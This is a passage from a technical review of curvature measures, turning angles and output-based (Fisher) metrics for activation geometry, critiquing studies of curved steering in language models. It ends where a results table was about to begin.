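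If curvature explains the gains, concepts with higher corrected ratios should benefit more from a nonlinear path, and concepts with ratios no higher than the flat control's should benefit little. Testing this would require measuring both the corrected ratio and the gain for all eight concepts in each model.

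## Curvature and its estimators

Curvature describes bending at a single point, whereas the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance depends on how far apart two points are. Researchers use the word "curvature" for at least four quantities, and a result about one may imply nothing about the others. For example, several studies of "curvature" in language models measure the angle between successive steps through a sentence, which does not describe the surface on which the data lie.

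### Turning of the tangent space

Chen and colleagues start from a sphere of radius r. If θ is the angle between the tangent planes at two points x and y, then 2 sin(θ/2) divided by the straight-line distance between them is always 1/r. They use the same expression to define curvature at x in the direction of y on any manifold:

Ω = 2 sin(θ/2) / ‖x − y‖

For example, Ω is 0 on a plane. On a sphere of radius 1, two points 60 degrees apart are separated by a straight-line distance of 1, and their tangent planes also differ by 60 degrees, so Ω is 2 sin 30° / 1 = 1.

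Chen and colleagues call the average of Ω over all directions, at very small distances, the absolute variation curvature. On a cylinder of radius 1, the tangent plane turns at a rate of 1 around the cylinder and not at all along its length, and the average over all directions is 2/π, or about 0.64. This is extrinsic curvature, because a cylinder is a rolled-up flat sheet and has no intrinsic curvature.

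One can estimate a curve's curvature without tangents by drawing the circle through three neighbouring points. The Menger curvature is 1 divided by this circle's radius. It also equals four times the area of the triangle formed by the points, divided by the product of its side lengths. Mirzaie (2025), in *How Many Points in a Point Cloud Is Sufficient for Accurate Estimation*, works out how many random points are needed to find suitable triangles everywhere, but only for curves in a plane and surfaces in three dimensions.

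### Volumes of small balls

Scalar curvature, written S, is intrinsic. It compares the volume of a small ball within the manifold to that of a flat ball with the same radius r and dimension d:

volume / flat volume ≈ 1 − S r² / (6(d + 2))

A sphere of radius 1 has scalar curvature S = 2. The cap within a distance of 0.5 from the pole, measured along the surface, has 97.9% of the area of a flat disc of the same radius, and solving the formula for S gives an estimate of 1.98. A plane and a cylinder both have S = 0.

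The distances must be geodesic. Archimedes proved that the part of a sphere within a straight-line distance c of one of its points has area πc², the same as a flat disc of radius c, so using straight-line distances would make a sphere appear flat. With real data, the geodesic distances come from a neighbourhood graph or a decoder, and their errors carry over into the curvature estimate.

The volume is also unknown, so researchers have to infer it from the number of points in the ball. In the example above, curvature lowers the count by only 2%. When the expected count is 2,500, it varies by about that much by chance. On a flat surface, a smooth 4% fall in density from the centre of the ball to its edge would also lower the count by the same amount.

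The Gauss equation, which *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* states in its general form, also gives scalar curvature from extrinsic bending. For a surface in three dimensions it reduces to S = 2κ₁κ₂, where κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest and smallest rates at which the surface bends, with opposite signs if it bends in opposite directions. This gives 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 for the sphere, 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 for the cylinder, and a negative value for a saddle.

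Curvature estimates based on extrinsic bending and those based on distances within the data are both unreliable when the data are noisy. Chen and colleagues point to tests in which Sritharan, Wang and Hormoz estimated the curvature of an ordinary sphere from its extrinsic bending. The estimates were biased, and the bias grew with the noise and the number of ambient dimensions. Hickok and Blumberg used distances within the data, and their estimates were also highly biased for 10,000 noisy points on a sphere in three dimensions. The errors of both methods disappear as the sample becomes infinitely dense, but this gives little indication of how large the error is in a finite sample.

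### Curvature of a graph

Ollivier–Ricci curvature belongs to an edge of a graph. Let one random walker take a single step from x and another take a single step from y. W is the average distance between them after the step, if one pairs their possible destinations as closely as possible. The curvature of the edge is

κ(x, y) = 1 − W(x, y) / d(x, y)

where d(x, y) is the distance between x and y. It is positive if the walkers can end up closer together than they started, and negative if they must end up farther apart.

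In a triangle with corners x, y and z and edges of length 1, the walker from x moves to y or z, and the walker from y moves to x or z. Half of the time both can go to z. Otherwise they end up 1 apart, so W and the curvature are both 0.5. On an infinite square grid, both walkers can step in the same direction, so they stay 1 apart and the curvature is 0, as expected for a flat space.

If the graph is suitably constructed from points on a manifold, this curvature converges to the manifold's Ricci curvature as the sample becomes infinitely dense. Ricci curvature is intrinsic and describes how volume grows in each direction. Summing it over perpendicular directions gives the scalar curvature.

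In a finite sample, however, the graph's curvature also depends on how the points cluster. Suppose there are two clusters of 20 points, each point has an edge to every other point in its cluster, and a single edge connects the clusters. Most edges within a cluster have a curvature of about 0.95. The connecting edge has a curvature of −1.8, because most neighbors of one endpoint are three edges away from most neighbors of the other. These values would be the same if all 40 points lay on a flat sheet. A graph of the seven weekday clusters could likewise have edges with strongly negative curvature between days, even if the points don't lie on a negatively curved surface.

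### Angles between successive activations

The turning angle uses the order of the tokens in a text. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activations of three successive tokens at one layer, the steps between them are v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₂, and the turning angle is

θ = arccos( v₁ · v₂ / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖) )

The turning angle is 0 degrees if the path continues straight and 180 degrees if it reverses. Unlike the other quantities, it depends directly on the size of the steps relative to the bend. A path through seven evenly spaced points on a circle turns by 51 degrees at each point, while a path through 14 evenly spaced points on the same circle turns by 26.

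The turning angle is also weak evidence about the curvature of the surface containing the path. A path that follows the equator of a sphere in one-degree steps has turning angles of one degree, although the sphere is curved. A path that jumps between random points on a flat sheet often turns sharply.

| Quantity | Describes | Does rolling up a flat sheet change it? | Does reordering the activations change it? | Effect of multiplying all activations by 10 |
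|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent-space curvature | Data surface | Yes | No | Divided by 10 |
| Scalar curvature | Data surface | No | No | Divided by 100 |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature, edges of length 1 | Graph of the data | Only if the graph gains shortcuts | No | None |
| Turning angle | Path of one text | Yes | Yes | None |

### Why tangent-space estimates are too high

The usual way to estimate tangent-space curvature is to run principal component analysis on each point's neighbours, take the first d components as the tangent space, and put the angle between two of these spaces into the formula for Ω. Chen and colleagues call the result the naive curvature because it ignores errors in the estimated tangent spaces.

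Even small errors matter. Suppose the surface is flat, but noise makes the estimated tangent planes at two points differ by 7 degrees. If the points are 0.1 apart, then

Ω = 2 sin 3.5° / 0.1 = 1.22

Curvature can be estimated by dividing the angle between the tangent planes at two points, in radians, by the distance between the points. Suppose the surface is flat and the points are 0.1 apart, but estimation error puts the planes at 7 degrees to each other. The estimate is then 1.22, the curvature of a sphere with a radius of 0.82, although the true value is 0. If the points are only 0.05 apart and the error is still 7 degrees, the estimate doubles to 2.44. On a smooth surface, the true angle shrinks as the points get closer, but the error does not, so using closer neighbours can make the estimate worse. Averaging over many neighbours doesn't remove the bias, because the angle between two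 planes is never negative and the errors cannot cancel.

The bias grows with the dimension of the manifold. On a sphere of radius 2, which has a curvature of 0.5, the tangent spaces at two points 0.5 apart differ by 14.4 degrees. If the estimate of one tangent space is off by another 14.4 degrees, the error on a circle either doubles the true angle or cancels it. The curvature estimate is then either 0.99 or 0, and the average is about right. On a high-dimensional sphere, a random error of the same size is almost always close to perpendicular to the true tilt. The two combine to about 20.2 degrees, and the curvature estimate is about 0.70 nearly every time.

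Chen and colleagues derive the probability distribution of the naive curvature for a sphere of dimension m. The distribution contains the factor ω^(m−1), where ω is the estimated value. For m = 12, this factor alone makes an estimate of 0.1 about 2,000 times less likely than an estimate of 0.2. In high dimensions, the naive estimate can have almost no chance of falling near the true curvature.

They tested this on spheres of dimension 3, 5, 10 and 12 with radii of 1 and 2, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.02 or 0.05 to every coordinate. The naive estimates were too high even without noise, and the bias grew with both the dimension and the noise. They sampled 1,000 points on the three-dimensional sphere of radius 1, 10.6 million on the ten-dimensional sphere of radius 2, and 145 million on the twelve-dimensional sphere of radius 2. The last two samples are very large by the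 standards of activation studies.

Their correction treats the estimated curvature as a distorted signal from which one can recover the true value:

1. Simulate many noisy samples and record how far the estimated tangent spaces deviate from the true one.
2. Fit a probability distribution to these errors. Chen and colleagues use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on a sphere, or a mixture of up to four of them.
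3. Calculate how likely each observed angle would be for every possible true angle.
4. Choose the true angle that makes the observed angles most likely, and convert it to a curvature.

The corrected estimates were close to the true curvature in all the tests, though slightly biased in some of the noisy ones. This shows that the distortion is predictable enough to reverse, but the tests were favourable to the method because Chen and colleagues gave it the correct dimension and simulated the errors on the same sphere whose curvature they wanted to estimate. For real data, they propose estimating the local noise and density and then running the simulations on a flat surface. They have not yet tried this.

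The correction also applies only when the ambient space has one more dimension than the manifold, because a single perpendicular vector then describes the tangent space. A 20-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional activation space has 4,076 independent perpendicular directions. Chen and colleagues outline an extension to this case but leave the calculations to future work, so no tested correction for activations exists yet.

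### Near-zero residuals in language models

*Latent Semantic Manifolds* reports two curvature measurements for the data surface in six language models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. It uses the activations of every token in a set of Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 per layer. Its main measure is the share of a small neighbourhood's variance that lies outside the leading principal components. This residual is zero if the neighbourhood is flat and the number of components matches its dimension.

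The residuals were around 0.00001 at all layers. The paper concludes that the tangent plane approximates the manifold well and that the geometry stays much the same through the network. But the residual depends on the number of neighbours and the number of components kept, and the paper gives neither.

This omission matters because any 21 points lie in a flat subspace of at most 20 dimensions, so keeping 20 components leaves a residual of zero, apart from rounding, even if the points are pure noise. With 31 points of noise in a space as large as these models use, 20 components leave between a quarter and a third of the variance. Readers can draw conclusions from a small residual only if they know that the number of neighbours was well above the number of components.

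The value is also surprisingly small for neighbourhoods of this size. If points are spread evenly along an arc of a circle of radius R, and the arc extends a distance h to either side of its centre, the residual after one component is about h² / (15R²). A residual of 0.00001 would mean that h is only 1.2% of R. Yet the paper estimates an intrinsic dimension of around 20, and 1,800 points are so sparse in 20 dimensions that a point's neighbours are spread over much of the cloud. If the value were correct, almost the whole cloud would be flat, with almost no scatter around it.

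Another possible explanation is that a few coordinates vary far more than the others. If those coordinates put 99.999% of the variance in the leading components, the residual is 0.00001 however the remaining coordinates bend. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance would test this. Running the flat Gaussian control described earlier would also help, as would plotting the residual against the neighbourhood size h, since the residual from a smooth curve should grow with h².

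The paper's other measure is the rotation of the tangent plane between neighbouring points. This is essentially the naive estimate that Chen and colleagues found to be biased, applied in a higher dimension than any they tested and with far fewer points. The paper takes the fact that this measure "remains bounded across all layers" as confirmation that the surface is regular, but any finite sample of distinct points gives a finite value, whether or not the surface is regular. These measurements therefore leave open whether the data surface in the six models is flat or curved.

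### The turning angle of a random path

Interpreting a turning angle requires knowing what it would be for a path without useful structure. In high dimensions there are two natural baselines, and neither is close to zero.

In a random walk, each step has a new random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the angle between two random directions is usually within about 1 degree of 90, so the turning angle between consecutive steps is about 90 degrees.

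If the activations themselves are independent, the path turns more sharply. Measure the activations from their overall average, and let s² be their average squared length. The dot product of two independent activations is then close to zero, while that of an activation with itself is close to s². Multiplying out the two steps gives

v₁ · v₂ = x₂·x₃ − x₂·x₂ − x₁·x₃ + x₁·x₂ ≈ −s²

Each step has a squared length of about 2s², so the cosine is −1/2 and the turning angle is 120 degrees. The three points form an equilateral triangle, and a path along two of its sides turns by that angle.

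Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, give a formula that connects the two baselines. They consider a simple random process in which each point is φ times the previous one plus new random variation. The terms in the dot product above become φs² − s² − φ²s² + φs², which is −s²(1 − φ)², and the squared length of a step becomes 2s²(1 − φ). The turning angle is therefore

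θ = arccos( (φ − 1) / 2 )

With φ = 0 the points are independent and the angle is 120 degrees. With φ = 0.5 it is 104 degrees, and as φ approaches 1 it falls toward 90. So the angle can drop by up to 30 degrees only because successive activations become more similar, even if the trajectory has no tendency to keep moving in the same direction.

Noise has the opposite effect. Suppose a path moves straight ahead in steps of length 1, but each point also has its own random displacement. The turning angle is 90 degrees if the displacements have length 1, and 109 degrees if they have length 2. In a language model, the identity of each word could cause such displacements, so a path that looks jagged may still contain a steady drift.

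Xu and colleagues encountered this problem in brain scans of people listening to stories. Angles calculated directly from the scans were above 100 degrees everywhere and showed no pattern across brain regions. When they estimated φ first and converted it to an angle, the angle decreased from auditory to prefrontal cortex, by a median of about 3 degrees. The indirect method is less sensitive to noise, but for positive φ its angles are never below 90 degrees, so it measures how slowly the activity changes rather than whether it moves in a straight line.

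They also studied WavLM, a neural network trained on speech, where measurement noise is not an issue. The directly measured angle fell by about 40 degrees from the first layers to the later ones, but it did not fall in an untrained copy of the network. It fell less for speech played backwards, less still for speech with scrambled timing, and least for white noise. The indirect method underestimated the fall, which suggests that slower change does not explain all of it.

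### Straightening across layers

Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, brought the turning angle from vision research to language models. They calculated the average angle for 8,408 sentences at every layer of GPT-2 XL. The angle fell by roughly 10 degrees on average from the first layer to the middle layers, then rose again for many sentences. An untrained copy of the model showed no systematic change.

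Curvature fell more in larger GPT-2 models and in models trained on more text. The fall was almost zero with 1 million words of training text, reached its maximum at 100 million, and was no larger at 1 billion. Angles were smaller in sentences that the model completed itself than in the originals, and smaller in sentences with more predictable words. Hosseini and Fedorenko propose that the network straightens the path so that it can predict the next activation by linear extrapolation, continuing in the direction of the last step.

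A literal version of this proposal is doubtful because the angles are so large. Later work by the same researchers describes the angle in the first layers as close to chance. If the path starts near 120 degrees and straightens by 10, it still turns by about 110 degrees, more sharply than a random walk. If all steps have length L and the path turns by an angle θ, repeating the last step misses the next point by L√(2 − 2 cos θ), while predicting no movement misses it by L. Extrapolation is therefore better only if θ is below 60 degrees, and at 110 degrees it misses by 1.64L.

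A correlation of about 0.3 between successive activations would be enough to produce an angle of 110 degrees in the formula from Xu and colleagues. The middle layers may therefore have smaller angles because their activations contain more shared context and less information about each word. Extrapolation could still work in a few directions, even if this doesn't show up in the average over all directions.

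*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) also provides evidence against extrapolation. At the layer where the path best predicted human processing effort, its direction barely persisted from one word to the next, and the paper concludes that the model does not use the path in its own processing. Still, words that force the representation off its recent course are harder for people to process.

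### The effect of context

In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the path also becomes straighter as a model learns from its prompt. They used Gemma-2-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and measured straightening as the angle in the first layer minus the angle in a later layer. For 600 story passages, straightening was greatest in layers 15 to 25, and shuffling the words reduced it.

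The main experiment assigned 36 common words to the squares of a 6 × 6 grid and generated a text by moving at random between neighbouring squares. After a long text, the model gave neighbouring words higher scores than other words, so it had learned the grid. The path through a new five-word sequence was also 0.75 standard deviations straighter than after a short text. Straightening increased with context even for moves that the model had never seen and had to infer from a hidden grid behind the words.

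Across five context lengths, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores for neighbouring words, but five averages that all rise with context will nearly always be highly correlated. Linear extrapolation also cannot explain the model's success here, because the direction of a random move is unpredictable. Away from the edges of the grid, the next move is equally likely to go straight, turn left, turn right or reverse, so the average angle is 90 degrees, compared with 120 for unrelated words. If the activations come to reflect positions on the grid, the angle should fall from 120 towards 90 without any extrapolation.

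The team reports Menger curvature as a complementary measure, but they first rescale every step to length 1. The Menger curvature for a turning angle θ is then exactly 2 sin(θ/2), so it adds no information beyond the angle. They also found that the path varied along fewer principal components after a long context, which is a separate property from curvature.

Other tasks gave different results. When the prompt contained eight examples of countries with their capitals, the path became straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer, but not over the answer, even though the analysis included only correct answers. For riddles, the path through the answer became 1.0 standard deviation less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context, and that only some of these mechanisms straighten the path.

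They also suggest that straightening in stories and grids reflects a flattening of the underlying manifold. Turning angles cannot establish this, because they can decrease even when the manifold's shape stays the same. One would need to measure the manifold itself before and after the context, with enough prompts to estimate its tangent spaces.

Angles also vary within a text. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) found that the path straightens briefly at the last word of a sentence, where the local intrinsic dimension is also highest. The largest step comes as the model moves into the next sentence. An average over a whole passage would hide this pattern.

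### Turning angles and output uncertainty

King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked whether a sharply turning path makes the model less certain about the next token. For each token, they averaged three recent turning angles and compared the average with the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, larger angles were associated with higher entropy, most strongly around the middle layers, where the path is straightest.

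The correlation peaked at about 0.15, so the angle accounts for only about 2% of the variation in entropy. But it was consistent across models and datasets, and at the straightest layers it was stronger than entropy's correlations with the length of the activations and the step size. In Pythia, it appeared about 0.7% of the way through a training run of 300 billion tokens, just as the angles began to fall substantially.

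To test for a causal effect, King and colleagues changed one token's activation at a middle layer by 20% of the length of a step and let the model continue. They repeated this 300 times per token, choosing the changes at random from different sets of directions. Changes in angle reliably affected entropy only when the directions came from the path itself, and the effect was strongest in the plane of the two most recent steps. Random directions and the main directions of variation across all activations had no reliable effect, even after the team matched the sizes of the changes in angle.

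This shows that the directions of the recent path matter for the output. It doesn't isolate the effect of the angle, because moving an activation within that plane also changes the step lengths and can bring the activation closer to those of earlier words. Other changes that altered the angle equally did not have a similar effect, though they should have if the angle alone were responsible. In the late layers of Pythia, the relation was even reversed, which King and colleagues attribute to changes that disrupted the ranking of possible next tokens.

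King and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million tokens with an added penalty on turning angles in layers 7 and 8. The angles fell and the entropy fell slightly on all three test datasets, while the prediction error stayed about the same. Rewarding larger angles instead raised the entropy on two of the three. The comparison used only sentences whose angles had moved in the intended direction under both kinds of training, so the effect on ordinary text may be smaller. Lower entropy means a model is more confident, but they did not test whether that confidence was better justified.

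## Distances defined by what the model outputs

One can measure a step through activation space by how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Graph distances and decoder distances instead add up Euclidean lengths, so they count a step as long if it changes the activation a lot. Measuring by outputs removes the problem that activations have no units, and the shortest paths are often curved. Several research teams have used such distances to argue that steering should follow curves. Their experiments show that the route through activation space strongly affects the outputs along the way, but not yet that a curved route beats a straight one when both methods are allowed to change the same parts of the activation.

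### Long steps with no effect

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and its answer depends on the activation h only through a weighted sum x = w·h, where w has length 1 and x is the log-odds of "yes". The probability of "yes" is then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A step of length 100 at right angles to w has no effect on the answer. A step of length 2 along w, from x = −1 to x = 1, raises p from 27% to 73% and reverses the answer. The same step from x = 9 to x = 11 raises p only from 99.988% to 99.998%.

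Real networks also respond unevenly to small steps in activation space. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) cites work on GPT-2 that found "activation plateaus", where such steps hardly change the output.

### The Fisher metric

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum of p_i log(p_i / q_i) over all outcomes i. If each q_i differs from p_i by a small amount ε_i, expanding the logarithm gives

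KL ≈ ½ · (ε₁²/p₁ + ε₂²/p₂ + …)

The first-order terms cancel because the changes in probability add up to zero. The sum in brackets is the squared length of the step under the Fisher metric. With two outcomes, a step from 1% to 2% has about 25 times the squared length of a step from 50% to 51%.

In the yes-or-no example, a small change dx in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p)dx and changes the probability of "no" by the opposite amount. Putting both into the formula gives a squared length of

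p(1 − p) dx²

The metric is therefore 0.25 at even odds (x = 0) and 0.000045 at x = 10. Adding up the lengths of the small steps gives a length of 0.96 for the path from −1 to 1 and 0.014 for the path from 9 to 11. The full range of log-odds, from −∞ to ∞, has length π.

Many researchers use the closely related Hellinger distance, which is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the probabilities, divided by √2. Probabilities sum to 1, so the square roots of each distribution's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. For small steps, Fisher length is 2√2 times Hellinger length, so both metrics have the same shortest paths.

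To apply the Fisher metric at an earlier layer, one pulls it back through the rest of the network, much as a decoder's metric is pulled back to its latent space. Each token has an unembedding vector, whose dot product with the final activation gives the token's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Let H be the covariance matrix of these vectors, weighted by the current probabilities, and let J be the Jacobian of the layers in between. A small step δ then changes the output by

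KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ

Rescaling an activation coordinate and its weights changes a decoder's distances but not this length, because the changes in δ and J cancel.

The metric can assign length 0 to a nonzero step. In the yes-or-no example, G = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so every step perpendicular to w has length 0. Researchers usually add a small multiple of the identity matrix to G so that these steps have positive length. J also depends on the rest of the prompt. H covers only the next token, so a step of length 0 could still change later tokens.

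### Mixing outputs and choosing the cheapest step

Even when the data don't lie on a curved surface, the output along a straight line at the last layer depends on which vectors the line connects. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. If two final activations give the distributions p and q, the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line between them gives probabilities proportional to p^(1−t) q^t. Moving in a straight line between the average unembedding vectors for p and q instead gives the ordinary mixture (1 − t)p + tq.

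For example, suppose one context gives "Paris" 80%, "Berlin" 1% and "the" 19%, and another swaps the two cities' probabilities. The midpoint of the straight line gives each city 24% and "the" 52%, while the ordinary mixture gives each city 40.5% and leaves "the" at 19%. The straight line thus favours outputs that are reasonably likely in both contexts. In an image model, the team found that the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured pictures of black-and-white dogs.

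Park and colleagues use this geometry for steering. They move the final activation in small steps δ that solve Hδ = εβ, where β is the concept's probe vector and ε sets the step size. In Gemma-3-4B, this disturbed unrelated tokens less than adding β to the activation did. They note that adding β also works well when nearly all the probability is already on word pairs that differ only in the concept.

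Steering usually takes place at earlier layers, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, address with the pulled-back metric. Let q be the direction in which the concept's score rises fastest. Among all steps that raise the score by ρ, the one that changes the output least is

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

with a suitable substitute for the inverse when G has none. For example, suppose G has 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal, q = (1, 1) and ρ = 1. The shortest Euclidean step is (0.5, 0.5), with a KL divergence of about 0.5. The formula gives (0.01, 0.99), with a KL divergence of about 0.02. This step is 40% longer but changes the output 25 times less.

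They tested the method on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". Their most useful baseline replaces G with the identity matrix and keeps the rest of the method. For the same change in the concept's probability, this flat version disturbed other tokens more than the original method did, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. They steered the two larger models at early and middle layers. The results are good evidence that the choice of metric matters for steering, but not that the data surface is curved, because G describes the network's response to a step and contains no information about which activations are common.

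### Four kinds of shortest path

Suppose activations lie on a circle of radius 1, more densely on the upper half than on the lower, and the model answers yes or no with log-odds equal to four times the horizontal coordinate. The shortest path from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) depends on the metric:

- Under the Euclidean metric, it is the diameter, with length 2.
- Along a curve fitted to the data, the two halves of the circle tie, each with length π.
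- Under a density-based metric, which makes steps longer where activations are rare, it follows the upper half, provided the interior is costly enough.
- Under the output metric, the diameter and both halves tie at 2.60, because the horizontal coordinate rises steadily along all three and the model passes through the same outputs. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix makes the diameter the shortest.

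An output metric therefore does not guarantee that paths stay near the data. It can even make the jumps that curved steering is meant to avoid shorter than the paths it is meant to follow. Suppose the model is certain of Monday at one end of a path and certain of Thursday at the other. The shortest route between these outputs runs through mixtures of Monday and Thursday and has Fisher length π. A route on which the model becomes certain of Tuesday and then of Wednesday is three times as long.

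Wurgaft and colleagues avoid this by fitting a curve to the model's usual outputs and measuring distance along it. They present steering along a curve of activations as following a density-based metric, but in their experiments they move along the fitted curve without estimating a density.

### Matching curves in activations and outputs

In their main language experiments, Wurgaft and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B with 49 questions about weekdays ("What day is four days after Monday?"), 84 about months, 48 about letters of the alphabet and 909 about people's ages. They read the last token's activation at layer 28, where the model has almost finished computing its answer.

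They grouped the prompts by correct answer, averaged the activations in each group, and drew a cubic spline through the averages in the space of the first 64 principal components. They then took the square roots of the output probabilities and did the same with those. Each output distribution has one entry per possible answer and one for everything else. For weekdays, both curves are loops with the days in calendar order.

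Three tests compare the curves:

- **Distances.** The team correlated distances along the activation curve with distances along the output curve, then did the same with straight-line distances between activations.
- **Steering.** They moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, along the activation curve or a straight line, and added up how far the outputs strayed from the output curve.
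- **Reverse test.** They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. An R² score, which is 1 for a perfect match, measures how closely these activations followed the activation curve.

| Task | Distance correlation: curve / straight line | Straying of outputs: curve / straight line | R² with activation curve: recovered path / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
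| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

Along the activation curve, probability moved in order from each answer to the next. Along a straight line, the jumps described earlier for weekdays appeared in all four tasks, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. The team concludes that the two curves are images of the same conceptual structure, and that researchers should steer by finding the right geometry instead of the right direction.

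The distance correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. When a curve passes through points in a fixed order, the distance along it between two points is the sum of the steps between them. If the steps on two curves are roughly even, both distances are roughly proportional to the number of steps, so their correlation is close to 1 whatever the curves' shapes. The researchers supplied the order for letters and ages, but found the order for weekdays and months from the angle of each average in the first two principal components. This does show that the model arranges weekdays and months in a loop. Goodfire traces that loop to the training text, where "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days.

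The straight-line comparison is also uneven, because it measures straight-line distances in activation space but distances along a curve in output space. Two confident predictions with no answers in common have a Hellinger distance of 1, whether the predicted ages are 20 and 30 or 20 and 90. So even straight-line distances between the outputs would match distances along the output curve poorly.

### Steering through labelled averages

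The steering test involves an intervention, so its results cannot come from the fitting alone. However, the curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers built these averages from activations just before the model answers "Tuesday" or "Wednesday", so putting them back tends to produce those answers. The straight line misses these averages. The score also favors those answers, because the output curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, and an even split between Monday and Thursday counts as straying from it.

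A path of straight segments from each day's average to the next would test whether the shape of the spline between those averages matters. If this path did as well as the spline, the benefit would come mostly from visiting the intermediate answers in order. This is a real possibility for weekdays, because Gupta and colleagues found seven clusters with little between them, though they studied an earlier layer and different prompts.

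The two methods also changed different parts of the activation. Steering along the curve replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while steering along the line replaced all 4,096 coordinates with a point between two averages. Some of the difference in the table could arise even at the endpoints, where the shape of the path doesn't matter. It isn't clear which method this favours, because the part of the activation kept by steering along the curve may help the model give a normal answer or may pull it towards the original one.

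### Starting from the outputs

The reverse test depends less on the activation curve, because it searches for activations using only the desired outputs. The search started from a straight line and adjusted ten control points, and the paths it found bent towards the activation curve in all four tasks.

Several choices made a match more likely, though. The search could change only the first 32 principal components of the natural activations, which excludes most of the unusual activations that might produce the same outputs. The R² score leaves out departures from the curve in directions where the curve hardly extends. For months, letters and ages, the team also penalised paths whose points had unusually large or small norms, to keep the search out of what they call a "high-norm shortcut basin". The need for this penalty suggests that quite different activations can produce similar outputs.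 The match for ages is also only moderate, at 0.47. The outputs therefore constrain the activations substantially but do not determine them.

Wurgaft and colleagues extended the method to surfaces. They assigned words to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and prompted the model with a long random walk over it. After fitting a surface to the activations, they could move the model's prediction along either axis of the grid while its position on the other axis stayed nearly fixed. A 9 × 9 cylinder gave similar results. The method can therefore handle two coordinates, including ones the model learned from the prompt, but the researchers again supplied the positions used for the fit.

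Their experiment with a simulated car is partly circular. They computed probabilities for the car's position from each activation's distance to points on the fitted activation curve, so the 0.99 correlation between distances along the two curves is hardly surprising. The video frames provide separate evidence. Along a straight line, the model drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while along the curve the car moved smoothly up the hill. The simulation also confirms that paths based on an unrestricted output metric can leave the data. When the target was the shortest path between two sets of probabilities, the recovered activations left the activation curve.

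### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Sarfati and colleagues studied a quantity that the model has to infer. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number, which the team calls the model's belief, closely matched that distribution. Activations for means from 300 to 700 formed one smooth, curved band, and activations for standard deviations from 20 to 200 formed another.

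They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Along the straight line between the two averages, the standard deviation rose well above 100. Along a spline through the averages for intermediate means, it stayed much closer to 100. Unlike the weekday test, this one checks a property that steering was supposed to leave unchanged, so the side effect is easy to interpret.

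The cause of that side effect is less clear. If the model's outputs were exact normal distributions and the activations fed directly into the softmax, the straight line would work perfectly. At the midpoint, the interpolation rule from Park and colleagues multiplies the square roots of the two distributions. For means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, this gives a normal distribution with mean 500 and the same standard deviation, whereas an even mixture of the two would have a standard deviation of 224. The widening must therefore come from a departure from these assumptions, such as the normalisation step before the softmax or the model's probabilities for numbers far from the mean. We can't tell which from a bend in the activation curve alone.

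Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes to recognise each mean and used them to update the steering direction along the way. This kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. They also predicted the activation for any combination of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate effects of the two, but the predictions did not match the true average activations. This counts against the idea that features combine by addition, which Olah considers the deeper meaning of "linear".

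An independent reproduction in 2026 supported the steering result better than the finer claims about the probes. It recovered both curved bands, the widening along the straight line, and the steadier spread along the spline. It could not match the reported accuracy of interpolating between probes, even with the original code. A reported drop in the number of dimensions the probes span at the last layer also disappeared under a different training algorithm.

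### Learning an output metric without labelled prompts

Fitting a spline requires the researcher to know each prompt's answer and the order of the answers. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) try to avoid needing either. They train an encoder so that the straight-line distance between two encoded activations matches the Hellinger distance between the model's corresponding outputs. Pulling ordinary distance back through this encoder gives a metric on activation space, and an optimiser searches for short paths under that metric. They call the method label-free, but it still needs a list of the relevant output tokens, such as the seven day names, and their tests use averages of labelled activations as endpoints.

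They repeated the four tasks with an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The two baselines, the straight line and the fitted curve, changed only the same 64 principal components, while paths under the learned metric replaced the whole activation. The table shows how far the outputs strayed from the output curve, measured on a different scale from the earlier table, and the probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

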